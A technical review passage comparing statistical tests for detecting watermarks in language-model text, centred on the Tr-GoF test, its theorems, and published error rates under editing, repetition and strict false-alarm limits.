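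The efficiency theorem holds under narrower conditions than the boundary theorem. It requires s to be strictly between 0 and 1 and allows no cut-off on small p-values. The experiments on language models use s = 1, 1.5 and 2, mostly with a cut-off, so the theorem covers none of the versions tested. Li and colleagues describe relaxing these conditions as an open question.

The gap may be technical. The proof relies on the fact that when the statistic is small, the observed shares of p-values can exceed the expected ones only slightly. It then applies a known result about the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. K_1 and K_2 are never smaller than 2(u − v)², so a small statistic has the same consequence for s = 1 and s = 2 (author's observation). The argument also shows that the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has an efficiency of R*, so Tr-GoF is not the only test that is optimal in this sense.

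A worst-case guarantee also does not determine how well a test performs on a particular text. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) raises this objection to earlier minimax work on the Gumbel-max watermark and proposes a test whose efficiency adapts to the actual next-token distributions.

### How real text departs from the assumptions

The simplest version of the boundary theorem gives every position the same Δ. The paper's supplement relaxes this, requiring only that Δ at every position be at least n^(−q) for Tr-GoF to succeed and at most n^(−q) for detection to be impossible. A remark in the main text swaps these two conditions by mistake.

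Δ varies widely within ordinary text. When Li and colleagues recorded 4,997 next-token distributions from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, Δ was below 0.0001 in about 11% of them and above 0.178 in about 43%. For such text, the positive half of the theorem has to use the smallest Δ and the negative half the largest, and the theorem gives no result for cases between the two. One practical workaround is to count the nearly certain positions as lost signals, since their Y values are almost uniform.

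The theorems also treat every spoiled position as pure noise. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) shows that this is too optimistic when an editor replaces a token but leaves the ones before it unchanged. The verifier recovers the same hash numbers that were used to choose the original token. The replacement was not chosen, so its number tends to be low. If the two tokens were equally likely, the replacement's Y averages 1/3, compared with 1/2 for noise (author's calculation). The effect is weak for replacements to which the model gave a low probability. With a five-token window, it also affects only one of the six positions that an isolated substitution spoils.

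A bigger difficulty is that editors do not choose which words to change at random. Ye points out that someone who keeps the likely tokens and rewrites the unlikely ones violates the mixture model. In the 10,000-token example, about 100 tokens are unlikely, including the 16 that carry nearly all the evidence. An editor who replaced those 100 tokens would remove most of the watermark by changing 1% of the text, without the key.

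Tr-GoF is optimal only among tests that use nothing but the Y values. If the verifier of that text also knew the model's probabilities, they could check which token the hash numbers select at each position. The selected token would match the unlikely token in the text at all 16 positions with a surviving signal, and by chance at about one of the other 84 positions with an unlikely token. The verifier would find about 17 matches, compared with about one in unwatermarked text (author's calculation). A real verifier could at best approximate the model's probabilities with a similar model. Li and colleagues leave open where the boundary lies for tests that use the full text and all the hash numbers.

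## How the test performs on text from language models

Li and colleagues tested Tr-GoF in 2024 on text from two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B. In 2025, He and colleagues compared it with seven other goodness-of-fit tests on three models and three watermarks. Tr-GoF outperforms sums of scores most clearly when the model's output is very predictable, though repeated phrases may account for part of that advantage. In more varied text, it performs about as well as Aaronson's sum, and several older tests do as well or better.

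### The original experiments

Li and colleagues used 1,000 documents from the news part of C4, a large collection of web text, as prompts. Each model wrote 400 more tokens per prompt, with a Gumbel-max watermark and a five-token window. The researchers compared Tr-GoF, with s = 1, 1.5 and 2, with Aaronson's score, the log score and the least-favourable score. Every detector had a target Type I error of 1%. For the least-favourable score, they tried three values of Δ and kept the best, 0.1.

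The paper's opening example shows how much small edits can weaken an existing detector. At temperature 0.3, the detector caught 87.8% of unedited texts, but 64.7% after a program replaced 5% of the words with synonyms. In a stress test that assumes the editor holds the secret key, changing the 5% of tokens with the strongest signals cut its power to 30.2%.

False alarms stayed near the target rate. The detectors flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of 5,000 human-written texts, depending on the method and text length.

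On unedited text, the results depended heavily on temperature. At 0.1, the sums missed about 60% of the 400-token texts, while the best version of Tr-GoF missed about 30%. At 0.3, Tr-GoF with s = 1 or 1.5 also ended with a lower miss rate than every sum. At 0.5, most detectors missed 1% of texts after 100 tokens, and at 0.7 they reached that rate after about 50, so the methods could differ little.

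The pattern was similar after random edits, in which a program deleted tokens or inserted or substituted random ones. Tr-GoF missed the fewest texts at temperatures 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.7, it missed on average two more texts in every hundred than Aaronson's sum did (a Type II error 0.02 higher). These comparisons favour Tr-GoF somewhat, because the researchers used whichever of three cut-offs worked best.

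Li and colleagues also translated the texts into French and back with machine translation models, then tested 200 tokens of each. At low temperatures, Tr-GoF with s = 1 missed the fewest texts. At high temperatures, s = 1 and s = 1.5 roughly matched Aaronson's sum. In the stress test with 5% targeted edits, Tr-GoF did best at most temperatures. The edits weakened Aaronson's sum more than the least-favourable score, as expected, because Aaronson's sum depends heavily on the highest Y values.

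### How much editing each detector tolerates

Another experiment measured how much of a text a program can edit before a detector stops flagging it. At temperature 1, the models either recited one of 100 popular poems or wrote a new poem in the same style. The table gives the average limits for OPT-1.3B, as percentages of tokens edited.

| Task and edit | Tr-GoF, s = 1 | Tr-GoF, s = 2 | Aaronson | Least-favourable, Δ = 0.1 | Log |
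|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited, substitution | 37.2 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 25.0 |
| Recited, insertion | 42.2 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 26.5 |
| Recited, deletion | 39.8 | 42.7 | 41.9 | 33.8 | 23.2 |
| New, substitution | 36.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 33.5 | 24.7 |
| New, insertion | 40.1 | 43.1 | 41.7 | 36.3 | 25.5 |
| New, deletion | 39.8 | 42.4 | 41.0 | 35.2 | 26.4 |

With s = 2, Tr-GoF performs much better than the log score but only slightly better than Aaronson's score. In the 12 comparisons across both models, it leads Aaronson's score by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, with an average of 1.2. With s = 1, it trails Aaronson's score in all 12. But s = 1 was the best choice for translated text at low temperatures, so a verifier who does not know the temperature cannot tell which value of s to use.

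The limits are high because the model has many choices at temperature 1, which makes each surviving signal strong. If a program replaces 39.5% of tokens at random, only about 5% of positions keep their signal. That is about ten of the 200 positions the detector reads (author's calculation).

### Other tests and other watermarks

He and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B continue C4 documents and answer questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for long answers. Each model received 1,000 prompts per task. The researchers fixed s at 2 for Tr-GoF.

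The experiments covered the inverse transform watermark and SynthID as well as Gumbel-max. In SynthID, candidate tokens compete in a knockout tournament, and the token with the higher hash number wins each match.

The rival tests differ in how they measure the gap between the observed and expected distributions of p-values. The chi-squared test divides the range into equal bins and compares the count in each bin with the expected count. The Anderson–Darling test adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected cumulative distributions, with extra weight near both ends of the range. Kuiper's test adds the largest amount by which the observed cumulative distribution exceeds the expected one to the largest amount by which it falls below it.

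The next table gives Type II error rates, in percent, for unedited C4 continuations at temperature 0.3, averaged over the three models. "Best sum" is whichever sum-based detector did best on that watermark.

| Watermark | Tokens | Best sum | Tr-GoF | Anderson–Darling | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 200 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| Gumbel-max | 400 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
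| Inverse transform | 200 | 38.7 | 51.0 | 33.6 | 21.8 |
| Inverse transform | 400 | 27.1 | 12.1 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| SynthID | 200 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 53.5 | 36.4 |
| SynthID | 400 | 44.4 | 25.0 | 24.5 | 10.4 |

Tr-GoF beats the best sum on every watermark at 400 tokens but loses to it on every watermark at 200. Even on 400-token Gumbel-max text, for which Li and colleagues designed it, it ranks fifth of the eight goodness-of-fit tests. This ranking is consistent with its optimality theorems, which concern very long texts and do not rule out other tests that are equally good or better at ordinary lengths.

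At temperature 0.7 and 400 tokens, almost every method works. Tr-GoF misses 0.2% of Gumbel-max texts (about 6 of 3,000), and the best sum-based test misses 0.7% (about 21).

According to the notes to their code, *GoF for Watermark Detection*, He and colleagues tested a version of SynthID whose hash numbers can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the original SynthID code uses only 0 and 1. They chose the continuous version because its statistics carry more information. They also left out SynthID's weighted-average detector, which they describe as performing much like the plain average, and its neural-network detector. The table therefore does not compare Tr-GoF with the strongest detector that Google could use.

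### Edited text across the three watermarks

For edited text, He and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 to limit repetition. They deleted words, replaced words with synonyms, and ran a stress test in which someone who holds the key makes targeted edits. The table gives Type II errors in percent for C4 texts, with 250 tokens for deletion and 300 for the other edits.

| Watermark | Edit | Best sum | Tr-GoF | Anderson–Darling | Kuiper |
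|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 20% deleted | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Gumbel-max | 20% synonyms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 50% targeted | 38.0 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 14.6 |
| Inverse transform | 20% deleted | 1.6 | 10.3 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Inverse transform | 20% synonyms | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Inverse transform | 50% targeted | 34.6 | 33.7 | 16.4 | 0.4 |
| SynthID | 20% deleted | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 16.9 |
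| SynthID | 20% synonyms | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 15.3 |
| SynthID | 50% targeted | 94.5 | 83.8 | 9.5 | 0.1 |

On Gumbel-max text with ordinary edits, Tr-GoF and the best sum perform almost equally well. On text with the inverse transform watermark, Tr-GoF misses over six times as many texts as the best sum after deletion. A likely reason is that Tr-GoF with s = 2 gives most weight to the smallest p-values. Gumbel-max concentrates its signal there when the model has many choices, while the inverse transform watermark spreads its signal over a wider range (author's inference).

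The gap is largest after heavy targeted edits, where Tr-GoF misses 83.8% of texts watermarked with SynthID and Kuiper's test misses 0.1%. Tr-GoF's one-sided truncation probably explains much of the gap. Edits that remove the highest values can leave too few small p-values and too many large ones, and a shortage of small p-values counts toward Kuiper's statistic but not Tr-GoF's (author's inference).

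Kuiper's test is detecting the tampering, so its near-perfect result does not show that much of the watermark survives. If a keyholder made the same targeted edits to a text that never had a watermark, half the values would come from the lower half of the range and the rest would be random. Kuiper's test would flag that text as well (author's calculation). The result is therefore useful evidence that someone had the key, but not that a model wrote the text.

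Which method handles targeted edits better also depends on the task. On ELI5 answers with a Gumbel-max watermark and 50% targeted edits, Tr-GoF misses 44.2% of the watermarked answers, while the best sum-based test misses 29.6%. Li and colleagues' finding that Tr-GoF resists such edits better than sum-based tests therefore does not hold for every amount of editing or kind of text.

### Repeated phrases

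Models often repeat themselves at low temperatures. In one of He and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1-8B writes the sentence "Don't beat them up" over and over. Because the hash depends only on the key and the previous five tokens, repeated text produces the same few Y values many times, and their distribution no longer looks uniform.

Repeated values help goodness-of-fit tests at low temperatures. When He and colleagues removed them from 200-token texts, these tests missed somewhat more texts and performed comparably to the sum-based tests. The results on question answering, which produced more repetition than continuing documents, also suggest that repetition helps. On ELI5 at temperature 0.3, the best sum-based test missed 39.9% of 400-token Gumbel-max texts, while Tr-GoF missed 8.4% and the chi-squared test missed 1.6%.

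Repetitive text from a model without a watermark could trigger a false alarm. Suppose a 400-token text consists of one 20-token phrase repeated 20 times. The verifier has only 20 independent values, but the threshold is set for 400. At a nominal Type I error of 1%, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would flag such a text more than 99% of the time, and Aaronson's sum would flag it about 28% of the time (author's calculation).

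Human prose is seldom this repetitive. On 1,000 human-written texts, all eight tests had false alarm rates between 0.4% and 1.5%. But He et al. give an example from C4 in which a basketball report, apparently a series of photo captions, uses the phrase "during the second half" 15 times. They warn that such text could cause a false alarm in a goodness-of-fit test. Counting each repeated context only once removes this risk, but it also removes the extra power gained from repetition. They expect heavy repetition to become rare in stronger models, and they say that detecting watermarks in predictable text without repetition is still an open problem.

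Repetition may also have contributed to the low-temperature results of Li and colleagues. Their software watermarks a token only when the preceding five tokens have not occurred together before. When they have, it samples the token normally at temperature 0.7, even in a text whose nominal temperature is 0.1. This probably breaks up some loops. However, if the model picks the same token as before, the verifier still recomputes the same Y, so masking during generation does not keep repeated values out of the test (author's inference).

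Removing the copies would require a separate step at detection, which Li and colleagues do not describe. The scoring function in their code repository, *Codes of Tr-GoF for Robust Detection of Watermarks*, sorts all the Y values it receives without removing repeats, and the instructions for computing those values do not include a step for removing them either. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop from 60% to 30% missed texts at temperature 0.1 would remain without repeats. The function's cut-off does skip every p-value below 1/n, as the paper's simulations suggested.

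### Stricter limits on false alarms

A 1% false alarm rate would be too high for many uses. A university that checks 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100. He et al. therefore also set the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000, for 400-token texts at temperature 0.7. On Gumbel-max, Tr-GoF and the best sum each miss 1.1% of watermarked texts, while the chi-squared test misses 0.4%. Tr-GoF misses far more than the best sum on the inverse transform watermark (17.3% against 2.6%) and on SynthID (18.0% against 4.2%).

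The heavy tail at s = 2 probably contributes to these losses, since the cut-off may not fully remove it (author's inference). He and colleagues did not test smaller values of s.

They also point out that most goodness-of-fit tests rely on simulated or approximate thresholds. Aaronson's sum, by contrast, has an exact known distribution for unwatermarked text of any length. For legal proceedings, where someone may have to certify the false alarm rate, they consider goodness-of-fit tests insufficient on their own and recommend combining several methods. Once the threshold is known, Tr-GoF takes only about two milliseconds to score 100 texts of 400 tokens.

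### Limits of the experiments

Programs made all the edits in both studies, and many of Li and colleagues' replacements were random tokens that no editor would write. The random edits were also scattered through the text, so the tolerance limits above are a poor guide to how much a person could rewrite before detection fails.

Both studies start from text that a model wrote. Neither covers essays that a person wrote and a model then corrected, although the mixture model allows for that case. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) says that few error rates have been published for such text.

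The models are small and old by 2026 standards. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, defend using OPT-1.3B on the grounds that detection is a statistical task and does not depend on writing quality. This is reasonable as long as newer models have similar next-token distributions, which neither study could check. He and colleagues found that the tests ranked in a broadly similar order on their three models, but the largest had only 13 billion parameters.

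The two studies are also not independent, because three of the five researchers behind Tr-GoF (Xiang Li, Qi Long and Weijie Su) are among the six who wrote He and colleagues' paper. That paper nonetheless reports many results in which Tr-GoF loses, and it compares each test with the best of several sums, which if anything favours the sums.

A brief search found no independent comparisons from 2026. Su is also an author of the 2026 study of OPT-1.3B, which compares a new detector with the usual sums but not with Tr-GoF. Su and colleagues address a different problem, checking a text while a model is still writing it. Each extra check gives unwatermarked text another chance to cross the threshold, so a threshold set for one fixed length no longer keeps false alarms at 1%. Their method multiplies the evidence from successive tokens into a running score. On unwatermarked text, that score has at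 most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the verifier checks. Tr-GoF, as Li and colleagues tested it, has no such guarantee and requires the verifier to fix the text length in advance.
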